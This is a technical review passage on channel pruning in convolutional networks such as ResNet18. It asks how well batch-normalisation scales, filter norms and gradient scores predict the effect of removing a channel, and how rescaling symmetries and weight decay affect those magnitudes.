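Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, had already derived the expected activation E while studying why pruning can make a network more accurate on new images. They hypothesised that the disruption caused by pruning itself helps, as adding noise during training does. They measured stability as the fraction of accuracy that remains immediately after a pruning step, and found that less stable pruning tended to give better final accuracy.

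In VGG11, a plain network, the correlation between stability and final accuracy was −0.73 when they ranked filters by the size of their weights and −0.88 when they ranked them by E. They attribute the stronger correlation to a better ranking, which made removing low-ranked filters less disruptive and removing high-ranked filters more disruptive. This supports using γ and β together, but only indirectly, because the correlation doesn't measure how well E predicts the effect of removing a particular channel.

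In ResNet18, using E didn't improve the correlation. Bartoldson and colleagues obtained a stronger one, −0.65 instead of −0.43, only after replacing |γ| in the formula with the signed γ, and the formula then no longer estimates the activation. E probably didn't help because it leaves out the bypass. At the end of a block, the ReLU acts on I + B, but the formula describes a ReLU acting on B alone. When Bartoldson and colleagues pruned a channel of a residual network, they also cut the bypass leading to it, so they removed much more than the score had measured.

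They also checked the bell-curve assumption in a VGG19. It was a good fit for the normalised values before training but a worse one afterwards, especially in layers near the output. They point out that E also ignores the weights the next layer applies to the channel, even though a channel with a high average activation matters little if those weights are very small.

### Comparing scales between layers

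Ye and colleagues argue that γ is comparable across layers because it always multiplies values standardised to the same spread. Network Slimming makes the same assumption when it applies one threshold to the whole network.

Even if small scales identify the least useful channels within a layer, a layer with smaller scales than another isn't necessarily less useful. Suteu and Guo compared a simple baseline, which removes the same percentage of channels from every layer, with several global methods, which rank all of a network's channels together. With 90% of the filters removed from a VGG-16, the baseline was the worst method on CIFAR-10. On the harder CIFAR-100, it outperformed every global method except their own, and in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet it outperformed theirs as well. They found that global rankings can remove too many channels from certain layers, particularly the early layers of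 VGG networks.

They also object that an L1 penalty shrinks the scales of important channels along with the others. They therefore remove β and restrict the scale to between 0 and 1, with a penalty that acts mainly on scales near 0. Removing β barely affected accuracy. A ResNet-56 without it reached 93.34% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.55% for ordinary batch normalisation. In such a network, a scale near zero does mean that the channel's normalised output is near zero, but only because there is no β to add a constant.

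Other work still uses the scale alone. *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* describes γ as determining a channel's importance because it multiplies every value in the channel. Batch normalisation does multiply these values by γ, but the channel's importance also depends on β, on the later weights applied to the channel, and on anything added to it afterwards.

### A zero scale inside a block and at its end

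In ResNet18, the effect of a zero scale depends on which of a block's two normalisations it belongs to. A channel normalised after the first convolution exists only inside the block. If γ = 0, it passes a constant to the second convolution, or zero if β is zero or negative. It then carries no information about the image, so the method of Ye and colleagues can remove it.

At the end of the block, γ = 0 means that the block adds the constant β to the bypass:

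O = ReLU(I + β)

In a simple block, I is never negative because it comes from an earlier ReLU. If β is zero, the output is exactly the input. If β is positive, the output is the input plus a constant. A negative β acts as a threshold:

| Input I | Output if β = 0.2 | Output if β = −0.5 | Output if β = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0 |

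With β = −0.5, the channel loses its weak inputs but keeps the differences between strong ones. With β = −3, it loses every input in this range. A block can therefore erase its input even when its last scale is exactly zero, so identifying a channel with a tiny last γ as a skip requires comparing β with typical values of I.

In a downsample block, I comes from the bypass's own convolution and normalisation and can be negative. If the last scale is zero, the sum is I + β, and the ReLU sets any negative values to zero.

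Most of the pruning evidence concerns channels inside blocks. Oh and colleagues pruned only the middle convolution of each block in ResNet-50, and Suteu and Guo did not prune the last layer of each block, so that its channels would still match the bypass. Liu and colleagues pruned a ResNet-164 that has its normalisations before the convolutions. A zero scale at the start of one of its blocks stops that block from using a channel of the residual stream, but the channel continues to later blocks.

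Frankle and colleagues included the last scales in each block when they set small values to zero, but they report the effect on accuracy for all positions together. Because the bypass remained in place, their result suggests only that a block's contribution to a channel is expendable when its last γ is below 0.01, not that the channel's whole output is expendable.

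## How well do magnitudes predict the effect of removing a channel?

Magnitudes are at best moderately good predictors of the effect of removing a channel. Within a layer of a network with batch normalisation, the measured effect has a Spearman correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 with the scale γ and 0.6 to 0.75 with the size of the filter weights. A score that also uses gradients reaches about 0.85 or more. Most of these tests date from 2016 to 2020. None compares the last γ of a ResNet18 block, which sets how much the block adds, with the effect of removing that addition.

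### The removal test

The studies share a design:

1. Measure the network's loss on a set of images.
2. Set one channel to zero and measure the loss again.
3. Restore the channel and repeat the measurement for every other channel.
4. Rank the channels by how much the loss changed.
5. Rank them by a cheap score, such as |γ|, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

Researchers call the ranking from step 4 the oracle, because it is the answer that the cheap scores try to predict. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, compute the Spearman correlation from the difference D between each channel's two ranks:

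correlation = 1 − 6ΣD²/(N(N² − 1))

where N is the number of channels. Four invented channels show how it works:

| Channel | γ | Rank by γ | Change in loss | Rank by change | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4 | 0.030 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 0.001 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 2 | 0.020 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 1 | 0.050 | 1 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Ranking these channels by scale puts the most important one first but the second most important one last.

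The oracle ranking takes a lot of computation. For VGG-16, it needs 4,224 evaluations of the loss, one for each convolutional channel. Removing a channel can also lower the loss. Molchanov and colleagues rank channels by the absolute change in loss, because removing the channels with the smallest absolute change kept accuracy higher than removing those whose removal lowered the loss most. A channel can therefore rank as important even if removing it lowers the loss.

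The effect of removing a channel also depends on what replaces it. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that replacing channels with their means did more damage to convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 than replacing them with zeros. One might expect the opposite, since the mean preserves any constant that later layers rely on.

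### Filter size without normalisation

Li, Kadav and colleagues introduced pruning by filter size in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2017). Their method removes the filters with the smallest sums of absolute weights. Within a layer, this sum ranks filters in the same order as the mean absolute weight that Longon used in ResNet18.

The 2016 study by Molchanov and colleagues tested filter size in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and in VGG-16. Their formula for a layer contains no batch normalisation, so a larger filter does produce a larger output. They used the mean squared weight, which ranks the filters of a layer in the same order as the norm. These are the average correlations within layers:

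| Network and images | Filter size | Mean activation | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

Filter size does poorly in the first four rows and almost ties with the gradient-based score in the last. In the first four, the network was trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, at a low learning rate, to distinguish species of flowers or birds. Its filter sizes may still have reflected ImageNet, while importance was measured by the loss on the new task. The study doesn't test this explanation.

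Mean activation shows the reverse pattern, and its correlation falls to 0.09 on ImageNet. So neither measure of size is reliable, even where nothing cancels the size of a filter. The correlation also varies with depth. For filter size in VGG-16 on birds, it is 0.57 in the second layer but only 0.12 in the eleventh.

### Scale and filter size in normalised networks

Some of the same researchers later tested networks with batch normalisation. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) set one filter at a time to zero in ImageNet networks and measured the change in loss on a few thousand images. They compared this change with |γ|, the norm of the filter's weights and several gradient-based scores. The table gives the Spearman correlations, including only the best-performing version of the gradient score.

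| Network | Ranking | γ | Filter norm | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Within each layer | 0.405 | 0.651 | 0.870 |
| ResNet-101 | Across all layers | 0.807 | 0.587 | 0.965 |
| VGG11 | Within each layer | 0.438 | 0.603 | 0.974 |
| VGG11 | Across all layers | 0.257 | 0.812 | 0.999 |
| DenseNet-201 | Within each layer | 0.471 | 0.737 | 0.849 |
| DenseNet-201 | Across all layers | 0.597 | 0.300 | 0.932 |

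The paper's abstract reports a correlation above 93% for the gradient score when channels are ranked across all layers. Differences between layers can contribute to such a correlation. If early layers had larger scales and more important channels, γ would correlate with importance across the network even if the scales within each layer were in random order. In ResNet-101, the correlation for γ is twice as high across layers as within them.

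The within-layer figures are the relevant ones for comparing channels in the same block. A correlation of 0.405 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the channels' ranks. The figure of 0.257 for VGG11 may be partly an artefact, because the researchers inserted some new normalisation layers, started every scale in them at 0.5 and trained them for only 12 passes through the data.

Within layers, filter norm predicts importance better than γ in all three networks, although normalisation cancels the size of a filter. The balance between gradient and weight decay could explain this. Under gradient descent, filters with stronger gradients settle at larger norms, so a filter that strongly affects the loss would grow larger, and its norm would preserve some information about sensitivity that γ lacks. Molchanov and colleagues don't examine this possibility, but if it is correct, filter norm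 should lose its advantage in networks trained long enough with AdamW, where the settled norm doesn't depend on the gradient.

The ResNet-101 figures cover the first two convolutions in each three-convolution block. The channels these convolutions produce exist only inside the block. The study also tested gradient scores at the blocks' outputs, where they did about as well. It reports no correlation for γ or filter norm there.

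A smaller experiment in the 2019 paper is closer to a test of skipping. It used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with a different layer order, in which each block applies normalisation, ReLU and convolution, then repeats all three. No normalisation follows the second convolution, so its output is B, the value the block adds. Setting a channel of that output to zero removes B for that channel and leaves the bypass in place.

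In this network, the norm of the second convolution's filters had an average correlation of 0.677 with the effect of removing B. Removing a small block contribution therefore tended to have little effect, as expected where the output mainly follows the bypass. Nothing cancels the size of these filters, so it directly affects the size of B. In the torchvision ResNet18, the last γ has that role, so the result is better evidence about γ than about filter size in that network.

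### What a gradient adds

A gradient score estimates the effect of removing a channel without removing it. Imagine a gate, a multiplier z, placed after the channel's normalisation:

output = z(γx̂ + β)

Normally z is 1, and setting it to 0 removes the channel. If the loss E changed at a steady rate as z fell from 1 to 0, the total change would be −∂E/∂z. This estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, so researchers also call it a Taylor score.

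The gradient for z follows from d, the gradient for the channel's output at one position:

∂E/∂z = Σd(γx̂ + β) = γΣdx̂ + βΣd

The sums run over all positions and images. Raising γ slightly changes each output in proportion to x̂, so Σdx̂ is ∂E/∂γ. Raising β changes every output by the same amount, so Σd is ∂E/∂β. Squaring the estimated change gives the score:

(γ·∂E/∂γ + β·∂E/∂β)²

The score uses the size of the parameters but multiplies each by how sensitive the loss is to it. Here are three invented channels:

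| Channel | γ | β | ∂E/∂γ | ∂E/∂β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small but sensitive | 0.1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0.04 |
| Large but insensitive | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0025 |
| Cancelling | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ranking the channels by γ would put the first one last, although removing it has the largest estimated effect. In the cancelling channel, removing the variation would raise the loss by about 0.2, and removing the constant would lower it by about the same amount. Deleting the whole channel should therefore barely change the loss, while setting γ to zero and keeping β should raise it.

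Training brings the average gradient close to zero, so simply averaging the estimated changes in loss would give every channel a score near zero. Molchanov and colleagues therefore square the estimate for each batch of images before averaging. If the estimates for two batches are 0.2 and −0.2, their average is 0 but the average of their squares is 0.04. A high score means the loss on particular batches depends on the channel, even if the effects cancel over the whole data set.

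The gate also has to come after the normalisation. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the score's correlation with the oracle for the first convolution in each block was 0.955 with the gate after the normalisation and 0.275 with it before. The normalisation divides out any multiplier applied before it, just as it divides out the size of a filter. For the same reason, an estimate summed over all the filter's weights is zero however important the channel is to the network.

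Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, also compared size with sensitivity. They worked with an Inception network trained on ImageNet and 100 validation images. For each image, they took the ten filters with the highest values of a score, removed them one at a time and measured the drop in the network's score for its top category. Activation size had a Pearson correlation of 0.07 with this drop, whereas gradient times activation had one of 0.92. (A Pearson correlation uses the values themselves instead of their ranks.)

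The contrast probably overstates the difference. Each correlation covers only the filters its score ranked highest, so it doesn't show whether activation size separates strong filters from weak ones. The researchers also warn that removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient, which favours the gradient-times-activation score. Even so, the result fits the 2016 and 2019 studies: the size of a channel's values is a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows what later layers do with them.

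A channel's importance also varies from image to image. When Dhamdhere and colleagues selected filters by a related score of their own, removing an average of 3.7 out of 5,484 was enough to change the prediction for an image. γ is the same for every image, so it cannot be used to tell which images a channel matters for.

### Selectivity and importance

A channel's function can also be unrelated to both its weights and its importance. Morcos and colleagues measured class selectivity, the extent to which a channel responds to one category more than to the rest:

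selectivity = (highest category mean − mean of the others)/(highest category mean + mean of the others)

A channel with an average activity of 6 for one category and 2 for the others has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5.

Selectivity did not correlate with the sum of the absolute weights in each filter in a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, and the correlation was negative in an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Selectivity was also a poor guide to the effect of removing a channel. In the CIFAR-10 network, the Spearman correlation between the two was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and later layers showed no relation.

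Morcos and colleagues cite Li and colleagues as evidence that filter size predicts importance, and reason that if selectivity also predicted importance, it should correlate with filter size. That doesn't strictly follow, because two scores can each have a correlation of 0.6 with importance and none with each other if they capture different parts of it. The direct removal tests are therefore the better evidence.

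These results don't settle whether filter size is related to skipping. A skipping channel can inherit any degree of selectivity from its input, and the study did not measure selectivity for features such as edges or textures.

### Redundant channels

Removing channels one at a time can make a necessary feature look dispensable. Suppose two channels carry the same feature and later layers need only one of them. Removing one raises the loss by 0.01, but removing both raises it by 0.5. The oracle ranks both near the bottom. Their scales could still be large, because γ doesn't show whether another channel carries the same feature.

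Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *OrthoReg*, examined what this does to gradient scores. Let h₁ and h₂ be the estimated changes in loss from removing two channels separately. The squared estimate for removing both is

(h₁ + h₂)² = h₁² + h₂² + 2h₁h₂

Pruning methods usually add the first two terms and ignore the third. If both estimates are 0.1, the separate scores add up to 0.02, but the score for the pair is 0.04. If one is 0.1 and the other −0.1, the separate scores still add up to 0.02, but the score for the pair is 0.

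One experiment removed random groups of filters, each containing 10% to 40% of the network's filters, from a VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-100. It compared the filters' summed scores with the squared change in loss over 100 trials. As the groups grew, the correlation fell to near zero in the ordinary network, but it stayed high in a network trained with a penalty that made the filters in a layer less similar. A score can therefore predict the effect of removing a single filter well but fail for groups.

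Frankle and colleagues set every scale below 0.01 to zero at once, and accuracy didn't change. This is stronger evidence than removing the channels one by one would give, because it also rules out that the channels were compensating for each other.

### Recovery through retraining

Pruning studies often report a network's accuracy only after retraining. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024, updated 2026), Feng, Tao and Wang trained about 37,000 models to test whether the damage right after pruning predicts accuracy after retraining.

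They measured agreement with the Kendall correlation, which is the number of pairs of items that the two rankings order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. The four channels in the first table form six pairs. The rankings agree on four and disagree on two, so the Kendall correlation is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

In each trial on the torchvision ResNet18, the researchers removed a random half of the channels that follow the first convolution in each block, recorded the loss, and retrained the network for 30 passes through ImageNet. The reported correlation between that loss and final accuracy was 0.19. It was 0.02 for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100. If the loss predicted final accuracy, these correlations would be clearly negative.

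Feng and colleagues also tested magnitude directly in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. They removed half of the channels from the first two convolutions of each block and compared the magnitude of the removed parameters with accuracy after retraining.

| Score of the removed parameters | Kendall correlation with final accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | −0.006 | 0.91 |
| Gradient score | 0.046 | 0.39 |

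The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance if there were no relation. Both correlations are well within what chance would produce, so the experiment found no relation for either score. The paper is therefore not justified in interpreting the negative sign for magnitude as consistent with the idea that removing smaller weights does less harm, or the positive sign for the gradient score as contradicting the idea behind that score.

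The design also makes a relation hard to detect, because random halves of a layer are similar. If a layer has 256 filters whose sizes vary by 30% around their mean, the average size of a random 128 of them varies by only about 2%. The experiment therefore compares selections that remove nearly the same total magnitude, and small random differences in retraining could hide any effect. It shows that total magnitude doesn't predict how networks pruned this way recover, but the smallest filters may still be safer to remove than the largest.

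In small networks, the damage right after pruning predicted the final accuracy. For a simplified LeNet5, an early network for recognising digits, the correlation between damage and final accuracy was −0.76 after removing 20% of the second layer's filters. It weakened to −0.14 after removing half the filters in all three convolutional layers, and it was also weaker on harder images. In the larger networks, retraining for a tenth of the usual length was enough to predict the final accuracy well.

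Deliberately choosing which filters to prune can still lead to very different results after retraining. In the 2019 study, Molchanov and colleagues pruned the first convolution of each block in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, retraining the network as they pruned. Its accuracy before pruning was 92%.

| How they chose the filters | Accuracy with about 70% of filters left | Accuracy with about 35% left |
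|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| Gradient score | 91.5% | 89.8% |
| At random | 88.2% | 71.5% |
| Smallest filter norm | 86.9% | 62.0% |

Choosing filters by their norm was worse than choosing them at random. Filters from all layers were ranked together, so the poor result may partly reflect differences in size between layers that are unrelated to importance. Magnitudes can come much closer to other criteria in other experiments. Lubana and colleagues removed 75% of the filters from a ResNet-34 early in its training on CIFAR-100 and then finished training it. Accuracy was 71.5% when they chose filters by normalisation scale, 72.2% when they used a gradient score, and 74.4% without pruning.

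Different criteria may also give similar results because they choose similar filters. Feng and colleagues cite *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (2021), in which Huang, Shao and colleagues found that many widely used criteria give filters nearly identical importance scores. Such agreement adds little confidence when the criteria measure nearly the same thing, as two norms of the same weights do. Not all criteria agree, however. In VGG11, the within-layer correlation with the oracle was 0.603 for filter norm and 0.974 for the gradient score, so the two ranked the channels differently.

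### Removal and skipping

A channel can be indispensable even if it skips. Removing a channel that overwrites its input with a new feature may change little, because several other channels may also carry that feature.

Removing only the block's contribution B comes closer to testing for a skip, but the result is hard to interpret when the block overwrites by subtraction. In the earlier example, the input is 6, the block adds −5 and the output is 1. Removing B restores the output to 6, so later layers receive a feature that the block had suppressed. The resulting damage reflects both the effect of restoring that feature and the loss of the block's own feature.

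Gradient scores could separate the two paths. A small change in I has the same effect on the sum I + B as an equal change in B, so both have the same gradient d. The estimated effects of removing them are

removing I: −ΣdI

removing B: −ΣdB

At a position where I = 6, B = 0.2 and d = −0.1, removing the input would raise the loss by about 0.6, and removing the block's contribution would raise it by about 0.02. Computing both changes in loss for every channel of ResNet18 would show which path the loss depends on, and one could compare the results with γ and the mix ratio M. None of the removal studies reports this comparison.

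In *REACH*, Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026) analysed a residual network, with blocks of the same form, that estimates how radio signals between vehicles become distorted. They scored each filter by the size of its activation times its gradient, and sorted the filters into those useful in all environments, those useful in only some, and redundant ones. They then used the share of redundant filters to set the width of a smaller network, which had up to 60.2% fewer parameters and an error less than 1 decibel higher. This result is evidence that the score helps in choosing a network's size, but it doesn't test how well the score predicts the effect of removing a single filter.

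Ngorima and colleagues preferred gradients to a method that divides the credit for an output between the two paths in proportion to their values. That division becomes unstable when the paths nearly cancel, as they do in a channel that overwrites by subtraction. Gradients avoid this, but they still measure importance. If later layers don't use a channel, d is zero everywhere, so both estimates are zero too, even if the channel's output follows its input perfectly.

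## Can the magnitudes change while the function stays the same?

Any scale γ in ResNet18 can be multiplied by any positive factor without affecting the network's output, as long as certain other parameters change with it. This is like a change of unit, as when 0.1 metres becomes 10 centimetres. Comparing the raw scales of two channels therefore makes sense only if both channels use the same unit, and nothing in the architecture ensures that they do. Raw magnitudes can still carry some information because weight decay favours some units over others.

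### Rescaling a channel inside a block

Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c:

ReLU(cx) = c × ReLU(x)

Take a channel between the first normalisation of a ResNet18 block and the second convolution. Multiply its γ and β by 4, and divide by 4 every weight that the second convolution applies to it. Here is the effect on one weight, at a position where the standardised value is 2:

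| | γ | β | Value after ReLU | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Where the standardised value is −3, the normalised value changes from −0.25 to −1, and the ReLU turns both into zero. The second convolution therefore produces the same numbers everywhere, although the scale has increased from 0.1 to 0.4.

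*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this symmetry for fully connected networks, where the factor multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias. In ResNet18 the factor has to multiply γ and β instead, because normalisation would cancel a factor applied to the incoming weights. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of all parameter settings reachable by this rescaling a scale orbit. ResNet18's eight blocks have 1,920 inner channels, and each channel has its own factor.

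The sign of γ is arbitrary too. Reversing the signs of a filter, its stored mean and its γ leaves the batch-normalisation output unchanged, which is another reason to use |γ|.

If all the inner channels of a block are scaled together, no convolution weight has to change to compensate. Multiplying every γ and β of the first normalisation by four makes the second convolution's raw outputs four times as large, and the second normalisation divides this factor out once its stored statistics are updated. The general level of a block's inner scales therefore doesn't affect what the block computes.

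This weakens the case for comparing scales between layers. Ye and colleagues recognise that size can move between layers, but they are wrong to argue that normalising the next convolution's output avoids the problem. The example above is exact even though a normalisation follows every convolution in ResNet18. Their own trick of shrinking the scales and enlarging the next weights relies on the same symmetry.

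### Rescaling a channel of the residual stream

A channel of the residual stream passes through several blocks, and a simple block's bypass has no weight that could compensate for rescaling the channel. The scaling factor must therefore be the same throughout a group of blocks. Every normalisation that writes to the channel must multiply its output by this factor, and every layer that reads the channel must divide its weights for that channel by it.

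The block code from PyTorch and the order of the whole network, which a user of the PyTorch forum gives in the thread *Downsampling at resnet*, show which layers these are:

| Group | Normalisations that write to a channel | Layers that read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial one; last ones of 1.0 and 1.1 | First convolutions of 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0; bypass convolution of 2.0 |
| 2 | Last one and bypass one of 2.0; last one of 2.1 | First convolutions of 2.1 and 3.0; bypass convolution of 3.0 |
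| 3 | Last one and bypass one of 3.0; last one of 3.1 | First convolutions of 3.1 and 4.0; bypass convolution of 4.0 |
| 4 | Last one and bypass one of 4.0; last one of 4.1 | First convolution of 4.1; final classifying layer |

Rescaling one channel in group 2 by a factor of 4 means multiplying three γ values and three β values by 4 and dividing 3,712 convolution weights by 4. The channel's value at the output of block 2.0 becomes four times as large. In block 2.1, the first convolution's weights on this channel are divided by 4, so the inside of the block is unaffected. The block's last normalisation multiplies what the block adds to the channel by 4, to match the scale of the bypass, and the sum is again four times as large. In block 3.0, two convolutions take the channel as input, and their weights on it are divided by 4.

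Max-pooling and average-pooling layers preserve the change in scale. If the values being pooled all become four times as large, so does their maximum or average. *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks* (Stock, Graham and colleagues, 2019) points this out for max-pooling.

ResNet18 has 960 stream channels across its four groups. Each channel has three scales that share one factor, which makes 2,880 scales. The remaining 1,920 of the network's 4,800 scales are the inner ones.

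Multiplying only the last γ and β of block 2.1 would change the function. Take the earlier example of a skipping channel, with sums of 6 + 0.2 for the input's preferred image and 0.5 + 1.5 for the block's:

| Change | Output for the input's image | Output for the block's image | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Whole channel × 4 | 24.8 | 8 | 3.1 |
| Only the block's contribution × 4 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 1.05 |

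Rescaling the whole channel leaves the mix ratio M unchanged, because both of the channel's outputs scale by the same factor. The relative scale also stays the same, because γ and the standard deviation of the input scale together. The preferred images and the sign of B don't change either, so the special cases in Longon's definition of M still apply to the same channels. Multiplying only the block's contribution, however, turns the skip into a mix.

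### Consequences for the correlation with skipping

Since M is fixed while γ is free, a change of units can alter the correlation between them. Suppose four channels of one block all have inputs with a standard deviation of 1, and someone rescales each by a different factor:

| Channel | M | γ | Relative scale | Factor | New γ | New relative scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
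| B | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The Spearman correlation between γ and M changes from −1 to +1, while the network still gives the same answer for every image. The correlation between the relative scale and M stays at −1.

The negative correlation in blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 therefore depends partly on the units that training gave to the channels. Raw γ is informative in the torchvision copy, evidently because these units are similar enough across channels or happen to vary in the right direction. A copy with the same behaviour but different units could show no correlation. Repeating the analysis with relative scales would remove this dependence.

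Filter size has a similar problem. Rescaling an inner channel changes one group of weights in every filter of the second convolution, and this can change which filter is larger. Suppose two filters each have one weight for each of two inner channels:

| Filter | Weights before | Mean size before | Weights after rescaling the first channel by 4 | Mean size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.15 |
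| Q | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.05, 0.5 | 0.275 |

P starts out larger and ends up smaller, although neither filter's output has changed.

### How weight decay chooses among the settings

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared parameters, which can differ greatly between settings that compute the same function. Suppose an inner channel has γ = 0.1 and β = 0, and the weights applied to its output have a norm of 1.6. The sum of squares is 0.01 + 2.56 = 2.57. Multiplying γ by 4 and dividing the weights by 4 brings both γ and the norm to 0.4, and the sum falls to 0.32, the lowest that this kind of rescaling can give.

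Stock and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network without normalisation, the smallest sum of squares belongs to exactly one of the settings that rescaling can reach. (Every hidden neuron must have at least one incoming and one outgoing connection.) They find it by going through the layers repeatedly and multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by

√(norm of outgoing weights / norm of incoming weights)

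which in the example is √(1.6/0.1) = 4.

Training also tends towards a similar balance. Multiplying γ and β by a positive factor and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor doesn't change the loss. A small gradient step therefore changes γ² + β² and the sum of the squared outgoing weights by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) cites several studies of such conserved quantities. Weight decay, however, shrinks both sums by the same percentage, so their difference shrinks too.

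At a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9, the difference halves in about 3,500 steps, which is less than one pass through ImageNet in batches of 256. So the effect of the starting units can fade quickly while the learning rate is high.

The balance is only approximate in ResNet18. Real gradient steps lengthen the normalised filters, as described earlier, which makes the outgoing weights larger. Some training recipes exempt γ and β from weight decay, so nothing pulls the two sides towards equality.

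In the residual stream, the balance is between all three normalisations that write to a channel and all the layers that read it. A channel that later layers read with large weights will therefore tend to have larger scales in every block of its group. Some of the variation in raw γ between channels may reflect how much later layers use a channel more than whether the channel skips.

### Equalising the channels of MobileNetV2

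Engineers use the symmetry in quantisation, which stores a network's weights as small whole numbers so that the network runs faster and uses less power. Eight bits give 256 possible values for the whole range of a layer's weights. If one channel's weights run from −128 to 128 and another's stay between −0.5 and 0.5, all of the second channel's weights round to zero.

Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues found strong differences of this kind in MobileNetV2 (*Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, 2019), after folding each normalisation into its convolution so that the size of a channel's weights included γ. The differences were so large that rounding to 8 bits reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy from 71.72% to 0.12%, about the level of random guessing.

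Cross-layer equalisation rescales each channel so that the range of its weights in one layer matches the range of the weights applied to it in the next. If the two ranges are r₁ and r₂, both become √(r₁r₂). For a channel with ranges 8 and 0.5, the method divides the first layer's weights and the channel's bias by 4 and multiplies the second layer's weights by 4, so both ranges become 2. It repeats this over pairs of layers until the ranges settle, and needs no images or further training.

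MobileNetV2 uses a ReLU that caps values at 6, so multiplying its input by a positive factor doesn't always multiply its output by the same factor. For example, multiplying an input of 2 by 4 raises the output to 6, not 8. Nagel and colleagues therefore replaced this capped ReLU with an ordinary one before rescaling.

| Version of MobileNetV2 | Accuracy at full precision | Accuracy with 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
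| Original | 71.72% | 0.12% |
| Ordinary ReLU | 71.70% | 0.11% |
| Ordinary ReLU, equalised | 71.70% | 69.91% |
| Same, with large shifts moved to the next layer | 71.57% | 70.92% |
| Original, with separate rounding for each channel | 71.72% | 70.65% |

Equalisation left the full-precision accuracy at 71.70%, as expected if the function is the same, and restored almost all of the accuracy lost to rounding. Rounding each channel on its own grid, which in effect gives each channel its own unit of measurement, helped about as much. So the original network's accuracy depended on its small weights, and their size mainly reflected the unit of measurement.

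After equalisation, several channels in the layer still had weights close to zero. Nagel and colleagues suggest that these channels could be removed with hardly any loss. This is more plausible than it would have been before equalisation, because a channel that stays small has a small product r₁r₂, which no rescaling of that channel changes.

Rounding reduces ResNet18's accuracy much less. With 8 bits, accuracy falls from 69.7% to 69.2%, and the full method, which also corrects average errors in each channel, brings it back to 69.7%. With 6 bits, the method raises accuracy from 63.8% to 66.3%. This suggests that the units within ResNet18's layers are less extreme than MobileNetV2's, but they could still be unequal, because a channel whose range is a quarter of the layer's still has 64 of the 256 8-bit values available. The method rescales only the channels inside blocks, so these results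 provide little evidence about the units of the residual stream.

### Identical networks that train differently

Two settings that compute the same function stop matching once training continues. If γ becomes four times as large while the function stays the same, its gradient becomes a quarter as large, as Ye and colleagues note in general form. The next step then changes γ by a sixteenth of the percentage it would have before.

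Lebeurrier and colleagues speed up training with PathCond, a method that rescales a network once before training without changing its function. They choose the scaling factors so that gradient descent adjusts the products of weights along the network's paths more evenly. Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer passes through the data. In a convolutional network, rescaling raised the best test accuracy from 77% to 80%. The benefit was greatest at low learning rates. The initial scaling can therefore affect what a network learns as well as the sizes of its final weights.

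Stock and colleagues instead rebalance the network's weights after every training step. They tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 in which every bypass has its own learned convolution, because their method cannot handle plain bypasses. With batches of 32, the network reached 69.7% accuracy without internal batch normalisation, compared with 68.0% for the version with batch normalisation. With batches of 256, it reached 71.1%, compared with 71.4%. Setting the scale of the weights by a rule therefore need not reduce accuracy much.

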